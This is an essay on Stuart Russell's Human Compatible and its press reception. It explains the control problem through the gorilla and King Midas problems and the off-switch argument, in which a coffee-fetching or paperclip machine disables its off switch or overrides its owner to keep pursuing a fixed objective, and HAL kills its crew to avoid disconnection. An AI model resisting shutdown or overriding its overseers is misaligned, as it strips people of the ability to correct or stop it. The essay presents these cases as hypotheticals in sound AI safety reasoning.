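# How the Press and General Readers Received Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

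## What does Human Compatible argue, and what are its gorilla and King Midas problems?

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is a book for general readers by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Viking published it in the United States in October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain the same year. Russell argues that artificial intelligence (AI) research has been based from the start on a mistaken idea of what a good machine is. He warns that machines built on that idea could end human control of the future, or even human life, once they become more capable than people, and he proposes a different way of building them.

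Russell makes this complaint from inside the field, having written its standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use the book. Its first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded, but reached no firm conclusion. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that he became convinced in 2013 that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

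The first three chapters deal with intelligence in people and machines. The next three cover what could go wrong, especially the control problem of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Russell worries most about superintelligent machines, which would make better decisions than people on nearly all real-world matters. The last four chapters set out his alternative, and a 2023 reissue adds an afterword.

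### The standard model

Russell defines machines as intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives." He defines human intelligence in the same way. An important difference is that machines have no objectives of their own, so people must supply them. The machine then looks for the course of action that best achieves them. Russell calls this way of building machines the standard model. The same approach is used well beyond AI. Engineers who design control systems for aircraft or insulin pumps minimise a cost function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare or profit.

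Russell objects that under the standard model, a machine given the wrong objective produces worse results as research makes it better at pursuing that objective. More research will tend to fix the familiar engineering problem of a machine that pursues its objective badly.

The first chapter gives a present-day example of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each user sees, and typically set them to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell claims that these algorithms do better by changing what people like than by learning it, because people with extreme political views are easier to predict. He blames this for many problems, including the resurgence of fascism. He calls the example a foretaste, because these algorithms are not very intelligent and their objective is only somewhat wrong, and he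 asks the reader to picture the same mistake in a far more capable machine. A reader in 2019 could easily have taken the example for the book's main subject.

### The gorilla problem

The gorilla problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contained much more intelligent machines. People control their surroundings and other animals because of their intelligence. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, Russell writes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

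Even if humans don't hate gorillas, the gorillas' fate depends on human decisions, such as whether to clear a forest or fund a reserve. Gorillas can't take part in these decisions or understand them, and their strength doesn't help.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, condenses the same reasoning. It argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than they are. Power here means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. This is close to Russell's definition of intelligence, so the step from intelligence to power is short. To reject that step, a critic has to show that a machine could be excellent at choosing actions and still lack the means to carry them out.

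Another way to reject the argument is to deny that "more intelligent" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, holds that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can be smarter than humans in general. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. He adds that chimpanzees nonetheless survive only because humans let them.

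Russell knows that the gorilla problem gives no reason to expect a machine to act against human interests. In an April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he told the gorilla story, then said the queasy feeling it produces leads nowhere except to the conclusion that people should stop doing AI. He rejected that conclusion, partly because of AI's benefits and partly, he joked, because he is an AI researcher. So he asked what exactly would go wrong.

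### The King Midas problem

People design their machines and choose what the machines are for, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Russell uses the King Midas problem to argue that this difference is not decisive.

In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He gets exactly what he asked for, so his food, drink and family turn to gold, and he dies in misery and starvation. His stated objective left out most of what he cared about, and he had no way to take it back.

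Russell credits the idea to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1960, Wiener had just seen a program by Arthur Samuel learn to play checkers far better than Samuel himself. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they need to be certain that the purpose they give it is the one "which we really desire." The danger he describes arises only when the purpose is wrong and people are unable to step in.

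A slightly wrong purpose can lead to a very bad result. Russell gave a more technical explanation of this in a statement that the research group AI Impacts collected in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Suppose the outcome depends on *n* variables and the objective mentions only *k* of them. The best solution will often push the other variables to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In one of the book's thought experiments, a machine set to remove acid from the oceans uses a method that asphyxiates humanity, because its objective doesn't mention the air. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known paperclip example, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

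Many people think the machine in the story is simply stupid. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this objection more precise, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems very well, but if its objective omits them, they don't affect which plan scores best. His reply rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell's example is that improving a self-driving car's driving will not make it start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

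The argument needs both problems. A misstated objective in a weak machine does limited damage, because somebody notices, switches the machine off, corrects the objective and starts again. The book makes this point in a passage quoted in a review on the website AI and Faith. Greater intelligence alone does not explain why a machine would harm its makers. The gorilla problem shows why losing control would matter so much, since the losers would have no further say in their own future. The King Midas problem shows how people could lose control of something they had built and instructed themselves.

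An objection to one problem may therefore not apply to the other. Someone who doubts that machines will ever surpass people in all areas rejects the premise of the gorilla problem, but can still agree that social media companies have made Midas's mistake. Others may think that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its owner meant and act on it. That is an objection to the King Midas problem, and the gorilla problem does not rebut it.

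### Why not switch it off?

Russell reports that AI researchers most often respond to these concerns by saying that people can always turn the machine off. He replies with part of what this report calls the off-switch argument. A robot whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so a plan that disables the switch scores better than one that doesn't. In his TED talk, Russell summarized this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and added that the robot might also taser the other customers in Starbucks.

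Russell argues that a machine given almost any objective will try to stay switched on, because staying on helps it achieve that objective. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, has said that machines will not have self-preservation instincts unless people build them in, but Russell's argument does not depend on such instincts.

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives, and he states it as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do.

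Under the first principle, the machine places no value on its own existence, as Thomas Hemphill stresses in his review for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. "Preferences" covers whatever a person would want their life to be like, so the principle does not require engineers to install a moral code. The third principle does not require machines to copy people, either. Russell gives the example of Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer. A machine that saw Lee play a losing move and inferred that he wanted to lose would have misunderstood him.

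The second principle is the most important, and a small calculation shows how it works. The calculation uses the model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing its owner. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the owner either allow it or switch the robot off.

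A robot might give a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to its owner, and 0.4 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an owner who knows which case is true, the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off. If the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, acting and deferring would both be worth +10, so it would have nothing to learn from the owner and would gain nothing by deferring.

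Let *U* be the action's worth to the owner. A well-informed owner who chooses sensibly allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative, so the outcome is worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The average of that is never below the average of *U* or below 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, deferring to such an owner is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

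Certainty becomes dangerous when owners make mistakes. The last column below gives the error rate above which deferring is no longer the robot's best choice, assuming the owner is equally likely to be wrong in either case.

| What the robot expects | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a sensible owner | Owner's error rate above which deferring loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (probability 0.6) or −20 (0.4) | −2 | 0 | +6 | about 43% |
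| +10 (probability 0.9) or −20 (0.1) | +7 | 0 | +9 | about 18% |
| +10 for certain | +10 | 0 | +10 | 0% |

In the first row, a robot with a very unreliable owner would switch itself off, and in the second it would go ahead without asking. In the third, the robot would bypass the switch even if its owner erred only once in a thousand times. The original paper treats human error more subtly, with people erring mainly when little is at stake, but it also finds that the surer the robot is, the less human error it takes to make it override people.

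Sometimes a machine should not let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The example also shows that the second principle does not guarantee that a machine will accept being switched off, because that depends on the machine's estimate of how good human judgement is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model. When the human is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but that does not mean it is sufficient.

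Another worry is that a machine that keeps watching people will grow more certain about what they want, and so have less reason to defer to them. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised a related doubt in 2017 when he asked Russell what would stop a robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct. His answer assumes that the machine interprets the evidence about people correctly. A machine that became certain too early would be in the situation shown in the third row of the table, but with a wrong estimate of what people want.

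Russell calls his goal provably beneficial AI, meaning machines that are uncertain about human preferences but can be mathematically proven to serve them. The existing theorems hold for small models like the one above, and he does not present the rest as solved. Machines would have to weigh the preferences of billions of people against one another, and those preferences change, possibly because of what the machines do. In *If We Succeed*, he adds two dangers that would remain even after a complete technical solution. Someone might build unsafe machines anyway, or people might let safe machines run everything and slowly lose their own skill and autonomy, a problem called enfeeblement in discussions of the book.

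### How soon?

*Human Compatible* does not forecast imminent disaster. Russell wrote that several breakthroughs had to come before machines could overtake people, and he thought it "quite unlikely" that researchers would succeed in the next few years. He would not predict more than that, and used a story from physics to explain why. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to draw power from atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk, and conceived the neutron-induced nuclear chain reaction.

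The case for starting work in 2019 therefore depends as much on how long a solution might take, which nobody knows, as on when the machines might come. Russell writes that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

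## Who reviewed the book, and how did they rate it as popular science?

The judges of the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award longlisted *Human Compatible* on August 11, 2019, two months before it went on sale. Newspapers and journals began reviewing it in early October, the week before publication, and most of the reviews had appeared by mid-December. Most of the reviewers wrote for British publications.

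James McConnachie reviewed the book for the *Times*, science editor Ian Sample for the *Guardian*, and technology journalist Richard Waters for the *Financial Times*. John Thornhill, a *Financial Times* columnist, also wrote about Russell's ideas in a piece that the *NZ Herald* reprinted. Steven Poole (2019) reviewed the book for the *Spectator* in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, together with Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, an account of the internet community known as the Rationalists. John Naughton, an academic who also writes a newspaper column on technology, reviewed Russell's book in *Computer Says Go* for the October issue of the *Literary Review*.

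*Times Higher Education* gave the book to John Gilbey, who teaches in the computer science department at Aberystwyth University, and the *Church Times*, an Anglican weekly, gave it to Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist and writer. Two science journals chose people who study the place of AI in society. *Nature*'s reviewer was David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Kanta Dihal, who led a University of Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020).

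In the United States, the science journalist Matthew Hutson reviewed the book for the *Wall Street Journal* alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, which came out the same month. Kirkus Reviews and Library Journal, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to order, also covered Russell's book.

Some of the verdicts below come from excerpts on Book Marks, a website that collects reviews, or in marketing copy, such as the praise page of the Penguin paperback and the e-book listing on OverDrive, a library lending service. The entry for Leslie relies on the encyclopedia article about the book.

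| Outlet | Reviewer | Trade | Date | Verdict | Full text or excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | Leslie | Academic (ethics) | Oct 2, 2019 | "Fails to convince" that a second intelligent species will arrive | Excerpt, encyclopedia article |
| *Times* | McConnachie | Critic | Oct 6, 2019 | Fascinating, but too hard in some parts and too easy in others | Excerpt, Book Marks |
| *Financial Times* | Waters | Technology journalist | Oct 18, 2019 | Rigorous, with a dry humour that keeps it accessible | Excerpt, paperback |
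| *Financial Times* | Thornhill | Columnist | Undated reprint | Takes up Russell's argument without rating the book | Full text, NZ Herald |
| *Guardian* | Sample | Science journalist | Oct 24, 2019 | The most important AI book of the year | Excerpt, OverDrive |
| *Spectator* | Poole | Critic | Oct 26, 2019 | Orderly, well reasoned and funny | Full text |
| *Literary Review* | Naughton | Academic and columnist | Oct 2019 | A conscientious scholar's book, full of information | Excerpt, paperback |
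| *Wall Street Journal* | Hutson | Science journalist | Nov 19, 2019 | Exciting, deep and witty | Excerpt, Book Marks |
| *Church Times* | Vernon | Psychotherapist and writer | Nov 29, 2019 | The book to choose on how AI will change the future | Full text |
| *Times Higher Education* | Gilbey | Academic (computer science) | Dec 12, 2019 | "Timely, vivid" | Full text |
| *Physics Today* | Dihal | Academic (AI narratives) | Feb 1, 2020 | Excellent writing on an overexposed subject | Full text |
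| *Kirkus Reviews* | Unsigned | Trade reviewer | 2019 | Accessible, though challenging for some | Full text, Kirkus |
| *Library Journal* | Jim Hahn | Trade reviewer | 2019 | The right guide for technology enthusiasts | Full text, Library Journal |

McConnachie's review probably ran in the *Sunday Times*, which shares a website with the *Times*. October 6 was a Sunday, and the e-book listing credits the Sunday paper.

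The *Wall Street Journal* seems to be the only large American newspaper that gave the book an ordinary review. The *New York Times* printed an essay by Russell in October, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) excerpted, and at the end of the month it printed an opinion essay by Mitchell that disputed his argument. Neither *New Scientist* nor the *New Yorker* appears to have reviewed the book.

Some outlets covered Mitchell's book but apparently not Russell's. The *New Yorker* gave hers a short notice, and The Christian Science Monitor covered it in *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*. In Britain, Prospect's *The AI delusion* discussed it along with two other books on AI, neither of them Russell's. People who relied on these publications that autumn would have heard about Mitchell's book, which says that superintelligence is nowhere on the horizon, but not about Russell's alarming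 one.

Other reviews appeared in more than one outlet, so a count of outlets overstates how many people judged the book. The technology site TechTalks published a favourable review in March 2020, which The Next Web republished. Curio, an audio service, released a seven-minute reading of Waters's review.

### Humour and tone

Most critics liked Russell's writing, and several mentioned his humour. Sample found him wry and witty. Poole thought his arguments richer, more detailed and funnier than those of the average Silicon Valley guru. Dihal wrote that the humour set the book apart from others on the subject, and picked out Russell's remark, at the start of his chapter on the misuse of AI, about "the rapid rate of innovation in the malfeasance sector."

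Many of the jokes are part of the argument. In the first chapter, Russell invents an email in which a superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell is mocking how calmly people await superintelligent AI, which he considers much more likely to arrive than aliens, so a reader could enjoy the joke and still take the danger seriously. Sample, who chose the book as one of the *Guardian*'s books of the year, said this was a lot of humour to ask of a book about the possible end of civilisation, but thought Russell had managed it.

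Reviewers also valued Russell's restraint, because they had seen the subject handled badly elsewhere. Dihal opens with a story from the book about a World Economic Forum meeting. Someone there asked Russell when superintelligent AI might come, and he guessed within his children's lifetime, adding that this was strictly off the record. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article citing his remarks, with pictures of Terminator robots. Dihal blames such coverage for making it hard for experts to discuss the dangers seriously, and she admires how calmly Russell takes it. Vernon was glad that the book had no humans fleeing from robots in it. TechTalks contrasted the book with shallow articles about AI systems that secretly invent their own language and plot against people.

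Reviewers also compared the book favourably with its rivals. Poole found Chivers's book pleasant but "rather dishevelled," and Russell's better reasoned and better organised. Dihal compared Russell's book with three earlier ones on superintelligence, by Nick Bostrom, Murray Shanahan and Max Tegmark, and judged his approach more practical and down-to-earth, "if one can say that about a book on superintelligent AI." The American bookseller Porchlight Books recommended it in an unsigned review, partly because Russell brings in so many thinkers that a reader could build a good reading list from it.

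### Was it too difficult?

McConnachie made the sharpest complaint about the book as popular science. In the excerpt on Book Marks, he called it "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs," because its technical parts are too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. He still found it fascinating and significant.

Russell had tried to deal with the first problem by moving the detail on search, logic, probability and machine learning into four appendices, about 40 pages in all. He promises in the preface that the chapters on intelligence need no technical background. Kirkus welcomed the appendices and thought Russell largely succeeded with nonspecialists, but expected some of them to find his detailed explanations challenging. It had a similar reservation about Mitchell's book, which it found surprisingly lucid overall but too abstruse in places. *Library Journal* recommended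 *Human Compatible* to "technology enthusiasts," a narrower audience than the general one Russell was writing for.

Others found the book easy to follow. In his Cato Institute review, Hemphill called it "a very accessible book", and Vernon thought it would suit both general readers and specialists. Dihal called it one of the clearest explanations of the concepts behind AI and said readers without a degree in the subject could follow it.

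Dihal made one exception, for Russell's definition of intelligence, which she thought might puzzle readers. But the example she quoted, that a machine is beneficial insofar as people can expect its actions "to achieve our objectives," is his definition of a beneficial machine. His definition of an intelligent machine has "their objectives" instead, and the book's whole proposal depends on the difference. Her mistake is some evidence for McConnachie's view, because if an academic who works on AI can confuse the two definitions, a newcomer probably can too.

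The criticism that the philosophy is too easy looks weaker. McConnachie's main example is consciousness, which he calls the biggest problem and accuses Russell of sidestepping. Russell writes that "we really do know nothing, so I'm going to say nothing," and that no behaviour requires consciousness. McConnachie answers that consciousness might be crucial if machines are to have purposes of their own. But Russell's warning is about machines that pursue purposes people give them, which need only choose effective actions. Someone hoping for a general introduction to the philosophy of AI could still want a chapter on consciousness. Vernon approvingly quotes the same sentence about knowing nothing as proof that Russell avoids hype.

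Hutson particularly enjoyed the philosophy, including the passages on utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. He also liked the discussion of how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, or against the same person's at a different time. Poole thought Russell was unusually well read in philosophy and literature for a computer scientist. Gilbey noted the references to fiction, from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, and felt that they helped Russell discuss a wide range of moral and economic questions.

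Vernon did find the philosophy lacking on one subject. Russell says that in an age of AI people will have to get better at living a human life, which he calls "the art of life itself," but Vernon found little explanation of what that would involve. This is a better example of McConnachie's complaint than consciousness is, because Russell raises the subject himself and part of his hopeful ending depends on it.

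### How the publisher used the reviews

Penguin printed fourteen endorsements at the front of the paperback, five from the press and nine from scientists, authors and people in the technology business. None is from the *Times*, *Nature* or *Physics Today*. As is usual in publishing, the quotations are selective, and the full sentences are often narrower or less favourable than the words quoted from them. Two examples in the table come from other marketing, one from the e-book listing on OverDrive and one from the American advance praise, which the bookseller IberLibro reproduces.

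| Outlet | What the reviewer wrote | What the marketing printed |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | Russell makes "a delicious excursion" into utilitarianism and the psychology of preferences | "A delicious excursion," as if describing the whole book |
| *Spectator* | Much of the book is a "brilliantly clear and fascinating" account of the history of computing and the difficulty of building true AI | "Brilliantly clear and fascinating" |
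| *Times* | Not quite the popular book that AI needs, but fascinating and significant | "Fascinating and significant" |
| *Kirkus Reviews* | Accessible and largely successful, though some readers will find it challenging | "Authoritative [and] accessible" |

The cut to McConnachie's review is the most misleading, because it removes the criticism and keeps only the praise that McConnachie conceded. The other cuts exaggerate opinions that were already favourable, since Hutson did call the book exciting and Poole did admire it.

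The longlisting also became part of the marketing, and the e-book listing prints it in capitals. The longlisting is a sign of early interest among business readers, but the judges chose the book before the public could buy it, so their choice isn't evidence of how the public received it. One of the paperback's endorsements comes from James Manyika, then chairman and director of the McKinsey Global Institute. The institute is the research arm of McKinsey, which the award is named after along with the *Financial Times*.

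The five press quotations in the paperback are mostly about how well Russell writes and how much he knows. Only Sample's mentions that a flaw in AI could lead to disaster. Judea Pearl, a fellow computer scientist, agrees most plainly with Russell's warning, saying the book made him "a convert" to its concerns about controlling superintelligent machines.

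## How did reviewers treat the gorilla and King Midas problems?

Nine of the thirteen reviews and columns that are free to read in full mention neither gorillas nor King Midas, Russell's two main illustrations of his warning. Only Hemphill, writing for the Cato Institute, names the gorilla problem. Three writers name Midas, and one of them uses him to make a different point from Russell's.

The thirteen reviews include two blog posts from January 2020. The longest of the thirteen is Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for years. The other post appeared on the Bayesian Investor blog (2020), whose author claims only a dilettante's knowledge of how to build AI. The thirteen exclude reviews that circulate mainly as excerpts, such as McConnachie's in the *Times* and Leslie's in *Nature*.

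| Review | Gorilla | King Midas | Other illustrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample, *Guardian* | No | No | HAL 9000; a coffee-making machine |
| Poole, *Spectator* | No | No | Paperclips, with a disabled off switch |
| Thornhill, *Financial Times* | No | Yes, for a choice later regretted | A robot that cooks the cat; the fossil fuel industry |
| Gilbey, *Times Higher Education* | No | No | Asimov, *Dune* and Forster |
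| Dihal, *Physics Today* | No | No | Terminator pictures; calculators and horses |
| Vernon, *Church Times* | No | No | None |
| Kirkus Reviews | No | No | None |
| Porchlight Books | No | No | Social media algorithms; the 2010 "flash crash" |
| TechTalks | No | No | Recommendation systems |
| Slate Star Codex | No | No | Paperclips; chimpanzees |
| Hemphill, Cato Institute | Yes | No | None |
| AI and Faith | No | Yes, as Russell uses him | HAL 9000; Adam and Eve |
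| Bayesian Investor | In one clause | Yes, against Russell's own proposal | None |

A reviewer can make a story's point without telling the story, so the count alone doesn't show what readers missed. That depends on what each reviewer used instead.

### Paperclips, HAL and the cat

Poole used Bostrom's paperclip example twice, in the *Spectator* and in a round-up of books for the *Telegraph*. In the *Spectator*, the owner of a paperclip-making machine forgets to tell it when to stop, so it turns every available atom on Earth into paperclips, including those in people. The owner can't turn it off, because the machine has worked out that it must disable its off switch to keep making paperclips.

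Poole's paperclip machine is a good substitute for Midas. It achieves exactly what its owner asked for, and the harm comes from what the owner left out. Unlike Midas's gift, the machine also protects itself if its owner regrets the request, so Poole's readers got the off-switch argument too. He drew the right general lesson, that nobody can specify a goal fully enough to rule out a catastrophic misunderstanding.

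One detail in his version, that nobody told the machine when to stop, could mislead readers into thinking that asking for a thousand paperclips would solve the problem. Bostrom addressed this fix in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine that is 99.9% sure it has made a thousand can become slightly surer by counting them again, and surer still by building better instruments to count them. Its objective doesn't penalize further checks, so another check always scores better than stopping. Alexander recalls that a big part of Bostrom's book explains why fixes of this kind fail.

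Paperclips are also a weaker example than Midas because hardly anyone cares about them, so the owner looks foolish for building a dangerous machine for a trivial purpose. Midas wanted gold, as many people do, and his wish still went wrong.

Alexander uses the paperclips mostly to explain Russell's remedy. He imagines a robot that thinks he probably wants a certain metal rod made into paperclips, but sees a small chance that he wants the whole world made into them. It asks him, because a wrong guess would take it further from what he wants. If it starts converting his dog and he lunges for the switch, it takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood him and lets him turn it off. This explains Russell's second principle clearly, but Alexander is less careful about the danger itself. He writes that people can't simply switch off an AI that is "truly malicious," because it will hide its malice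 and stop them, whereas Russell's coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch even though it isn't malicious.

Sample's two illustrations in the *Guardian* fit the off-switch argument better than they fit Midas. The coffee-making machine is the clearer of the two, because its only purpose is to make coffee and that alone gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. HAL is protecting its mission, which fits Russell's argument. But it also has a human voice and tells an astronaut that it is afraid, so many viewers will conclude that it has gone mad or wants to live, neither of which Russell's argument requires.

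In the column that the NZ Herald reprinted, Thornhill used a domestic example. A parent who is running late asks a care robot to feed the children. The robot finds the fridge empty, calculates the nutritional value of the family cat, and serves the cat as a fricassee. This is easier to believe than a planet turned into paperclips, and it has the same basic structure as the Midas problem, since the robot's objective covers nutrition but omits the children's love for their pet.

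However, the cat example does little to show why anyone should fear extinction, because the family can switch the robot off and send it back. Russell used the example to reassure his audience in his 2017 TED talk. He said that one such incident would finish the domestic robot industry, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem long before machines become superintelligent. Thornhill instead puts the cat first in a list of dangers that goes on to terrorist drones and human extinction, but he leaves out the argument about off switches and power that would connect the cat to extinction.

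A contributor to Five Books, a website of book recommendations, compares badly programmed AI to targets for public services. A hospital that must admit people within a set time, for example, finds somewhere to park them. This comparison works better than the Midas story as an answer to Brooks's objection that a machine clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing. The hospital's staff know what the target is for, but they game it anyway because others judge them by the target, not by whether they serve its purpose. The example doesn't illustrate the loss of control, however, because a government can always change the target.

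### Midas as a man who changed his mind

Thornhill is the only newspaper writer of the group to name Midas. He does so after describing the danger, while listing difficulties with Russell's remedy. He asks who decides what people prefer, how to weigh the old against the young and the unborn, and what would happen if people, like Midas, made "a dumb choice" and later changed their minds.

In Russell's telling, Midas doesn't change his mind. He never wanted his food or family turned to gold, but he stated a wish that included them. A machine that was unsure what he meant could have asked about his food before granting the wish. Asking helps less when someone sincerely wants one thing on Monday and the opposite on Friday, because the machine still has to decide which preference to serve. Russell treats changing preferences as a separate difficulty and doesn't claim to have solved it. Thornhill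 asks a fair question about Russell's proposal, but his example, Midas, illustrates the danger that the proposal is meant to prevent.

This is an easy mistake to make because in Ovid's version of the legend, the god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river, so the story is about a foolish choice and a lucky escape. Russell tells the harsher version, in which Midas dies. He needs that ending because Wiener warned about machines whose operation people cannot effectively interfere with.

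Thornhill comes closer to the Midas problem with an example he doesn't connect to Midas. He quotes Russell comparing the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that people set up to maximise profit, and which "has outwitted the rest of the human race." The example combines the wrong objective with the loss of power, as the book does. Thornhill then compares the task facing computer scientists to that of economists who design carbon taxes. But a carbon tax adds one missing item to a company's objective after somebody has noticed the omission, whereas Russell wants machines that stay cautious about the items nobody has thought of yet.

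Leaving Midas out can also make Russell's solution look strange. In the *Church Times*, Vernon reports that Russell wants machines to benefit people while what this involves "remains unclear." Without an example of a clear instruction going wrong, it is hard to see why anyone would want it left unclear. Vernon doubts that this is humanly possible, because the people rich enough to build AI are likely to have "clearly specified, not open-ended, life goals." Midas also had a clearly specified goal, so Vernon is objecting to Russell's solution by describing the problem it is meant to solve.

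### What happened to the gorilla

None of the newspaper and magazine reviewers used another story to make the gorilla problem's point, though several expressed part of the idea abstractly. Kirkus Reviews quotes Russell on bringing "a second intelligent species" to Earth and on why making something smarter than yourself might be a bad idea. Naughton opens his review with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good's proviso raises the question of power but doesn't describe life with a machine that is not docile.

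The closest match to the gorilla problem is in TechTalks, whose reviewer observes that humans used their minds to take control of the entire world, then asks whether they can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines of much greater intelligence. The reviewer answers "probably not," given how little attention the control problem was getting. The review doesn't mention gorillas, but its question uses almost the same words as Russell's definition of the gorilla problem, which Hemphill quotes.

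Gilbey also comes close to the gorilla problem in *Times Higher Education*. He asks whether people are building an intelligence that will support human ambitions, or one that will focus on "reinforcing its own goals" and "ultimately out-evolve us." The second outcome resembles the gorillas' position, with humans overtaken by something that came after them. But under the standard model, a machine has only the goals people give it. Gilbey's readers would learn that humans might lose their place, but would probably blame the machine's own ambitions. The fiction he mentions doesn't correct that impression. Humanity has outlawed thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a response to the gorilla problem which Russell rejects, and Forster's *The Machine Stops* is about enfeeblement.

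Animals appear in two other reviews. Dihal mentions horses when describing an argument that Russell rejects, that superhuman intelligence is nothing to fear because calculators and horses haven't taken over the world. Alexander quotes Russell's reply to Kevin Kelly about chimpanzees, which makes the same argument as the gorilla problem. But he quotes it because it refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and he doesn't discuss the chimpanzees' situation.

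Poole comes close to the gorilla problem at the end of his review. He reports an AI researcher's view, taken from Chivers's book, that the idea of an intelligent thing destroying the world is silly and hardly fits the meaning of "intelligence". Poole replies that readers should look out of the window to see how the only known example is doing. He is thinking of what humans have done to the planet, while Russell's argument is about what they have done to the other apes.

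Reviews that describe the gorilla problem abstractly leave out how gorillas lost out to humans. Library Journal's reviewer begins with the possibility of "conflict between humankind and intelligent machines," which is what most people picture after decades of films about it. Gorillas never fought a war against humans, and many of the people who cleared their forests had probably never thought about gorillas. Their example shows that machines could harm us without hostile feelings, so a reader who expects a war may be wrongly reassured to hear that machines have none.

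### The reviews that named them

Hemphill begins by dividing AI into three stages. The last, which he calls artificial super intelligence, ranges from machines slightly better than people at thinking to machines "trillions of times smarter." He then quotes Russell on the gorillas. The comparison is especially useful after a figure like trillions because it shows that a modest advantage in intelligence was enough to give humans all the power over gorillas.

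From there, Hemphill's Cato Institute review goes directly to the off-switch argument, in which a machine resists being turned off for the sake of its "prescribed objective." (He writes that it will be impossible for humans to disable the off switch, but he must mean impossible to use it.) He leaves out the King Midas problem. If the prescribed objective were the right one, nobody would need to turn the machine off, and Hemphill doesn't explain how it could be wrong. Poole, by contrast, explains the problem of a wrong objective but says little about relative power.

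Near the end, Hemphill partly fills the gap by citing the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who warned that many problems come from the unforeseen consequences of "apparently benign technologies" used on a massive scale. That warning fits a golden touch fairly well, but it also fits pesticides and cars. Russell makes the narrower claim that the same mistake in a machine's instructions does more harm when the machine is more capable.

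The reviewer for AI and Faith tells the Midas story as Russell does and correctly presents it as the fate that awaits people if they keep building machines under the standard model. The reviewer also mentions HAL as a reminder of how hard it is to keep power over machines more powerful than their makers. The two examples together cover more of Russell's argument than any of the newspaper pieces do.

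The reviewer, who is a Christian, then treats Midas as one of many myths in which humans are not wise enough for superpowers, and presents Adam and Eve, who wanted to be like God, as a warning to the whole enterprise of AI. The reviewer thinks it is proud to believe that people can specify precisely what a very powerful machine should optimise, and Russell also thinks that belief is false. But the biblical story suggests that people should give up the ambition itself, while Russell wants to keep it and build machines that don't depend on anyone stating a perfect wish.

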